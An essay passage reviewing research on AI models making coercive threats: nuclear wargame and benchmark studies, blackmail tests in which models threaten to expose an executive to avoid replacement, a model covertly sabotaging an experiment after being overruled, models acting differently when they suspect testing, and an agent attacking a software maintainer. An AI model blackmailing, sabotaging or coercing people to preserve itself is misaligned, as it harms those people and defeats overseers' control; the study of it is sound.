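Some of this behaviour follows from the rules. Each turn, the side that made the more drastic move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, so a nuclear threat could win ground at once, whether or not the opponent gave way. Unlike the AI in the worked example, Payne's models therefore never had to choose whether to carry out a threat that could no longer gain them anything.

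The models also had little to lose from a nuclear war. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The result counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so one side could win by launching a nuclear attack.

The instructions also encouraged threats. In one scenario the models were told that backing down would drive allies away, and in another that failing to strike first "means certain destruction". Payne describes the models as reasoning spontaneously about credibility, but their instructions for every turn included rating the other side's credibility and stating their own resolve. The number of threats is therefore weak evidence of how often models would make them unprompted.

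The scoring does not fully explain the models' choices. They chose to return to pre-crisis positions 45 times but never chose the smallest concession, which was only 5 points lower on a scale that ran to 1,000 and so would have made almost no difference to the score. Payne suggests that training may make giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

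The games with deadlines came closest to the argument about an AI with nothing left to lose. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and won none of its four games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. In one game it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The attack was a gamble rather than revenge, because it could still win the game. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios might have caused part of the change.

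### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions instead of games in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise governments in 151 invented situations. In 76 of these, the model had to say how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate, choosing between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to turn the situations into 9,514 questions. Each model answered each question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

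The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of their answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Sceptics might expect this pattern, since a threat is easy to make but would harm the state that carried it out. But the benchmark had no questions about what a state should do if the other side ignored its threat, which is the situation the sceptics' argument is about.

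The two studies' results differ less than their headline figures suggest. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across both sides. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap up to 95% probably comes from rules that rewarded escalation and from each side reacting to the other.

In the benchmark, a model also often gave different answers to the same question. Its five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for some of the variation. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that copies of one model in the same situation would usually decide alike, so an AI could not be sure that its copies would all back down or all strike.

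The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and raising the idea of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most 8 percentage points. Some of the differences between countries may reflect real policy, since some models mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if a model's readiness to threaten depends this much on the role it is given, neither study can show how readily it would make threats on its own behalf.

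### Threatening to expose an executive

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests in which models made threats on their own behalf. The tests put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main version, the model had instructions to promote American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle would replace it that afternoon with a model that shared the company's new goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

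Many of the models threatened to expose Kyle. One message from Claude Opus 4 ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The message contained a demand, a threat and an assurance, as Schelling's account of coercion requires. In another run, an earlier Claude model listed its options before acting and chose to threaten him. Its other options included immediately telling his wife or the whole staff, which would have used up its leverage.

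In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made such a threat 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. GPT-4o did so 15% of the time and Qwen3-235B 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so until Anthropic added a little to its instructions, after which it made the threat 12% of the time.

The models' behaviour changed with their incentives, much as the theories assume. None of them made a threat when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's, but either one alone was enough to produce some threats. However, the researchers had closed off the alternatives to threats by including emails that implied colleagues had already failed to persuade Kyle and nobody could overrule him in time. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, expects that many of the models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. He adds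 that companies replace AI systems all the time, so a model could easily be in a similar position.

Carrying out the threats that models made in these tests would have done the models almost no harm. It meant sending a few emails, and a model that was about to be shut down would have been no worse off for sending them. The published rates also measure how often models made threats, not how often they carried them out after a refusal. The tests are therefore good evidence that models can think of extortion without being told to, but they do not show whether a model would carry out a threat that harmed itself.

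### What later models did

Anthropic later changed how it trains its models. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer* (2026), the company blames the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test.

A perfect score on a known test may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on similar artificial scenarios. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A threat to cause a blackout would be very different from the blackmail test, which involves an executive's affair.

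Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real before it acted, and Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real. Tests could therefore understate how often models misbehave outside them.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other kinds of misbehaviour in newer models. In one simulation, a model working at an AI company objected to an experiment, and its managers overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would probably restart it. The model already had the access it needed, so it did not need to make a threat. Only one of the other 11 models did anything in secret, in a single run. Lynch and colleagues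 warn that they were searching for failures and that their rates are rough. Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

### A real dispute with a software maintainer

Lynch and colleagues also describe an incident outside the laboratory. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free programming library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues interpret as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also reported on an agent that had put pressure on a real software maintainer.

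The matplotlib agent published an article attacking its victim instead of threatening to. The victim has a reason to comply only if he expects more attacks, as with a first outage, or thinks the agent would take the article down in return. The agent also lost very little by attacking him, as with the threats to Kyle.

### What a better test would measure

None of these studies involved a threat that would destroy the model making it. Researchers could test one by giving a model a long simulated task that depends on a system another party also needs, such as a shared pool of computing time. The model could demand something and threaten to shut the system down, and the other party would refuse. Researchers would then measure how often the model carried out the threat.

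The researchers would need to vary how much the model lost by carrying out its threat. If it usually did so when it had nothing to lose and almost never when it had a lot to lose, that would fit what the sceptic expects. If it did so equally often in both cases, something other than its losses would explain its behaviour, such as a habit of carrying out its threats. A version in which the shutdown harmed only the other party would help separate the model's concern for its own task from reluctance to cause harm.

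They would also have to count how often the model carried out its threat after the other party gave in, because people's best response to a threat depends on the difference between that rate and the rate after a refusal.

Such a test would not need many runs. A model with at least a 20% chance of striking after each refusal would get through 20 independent refusals without a strike only about 1% of the time. Making the loss matter to the model would be harder. In a simulation the loss is usually a sentence in the instructions, which a model that recognised the test could ignore. Researchers could take computing time away from real work, but a model that kept no goals from one session to the next might have no use for that time. If it shut the system down anyway, that would be weak evidence of how a misaligned AI with plans for the following year would act.
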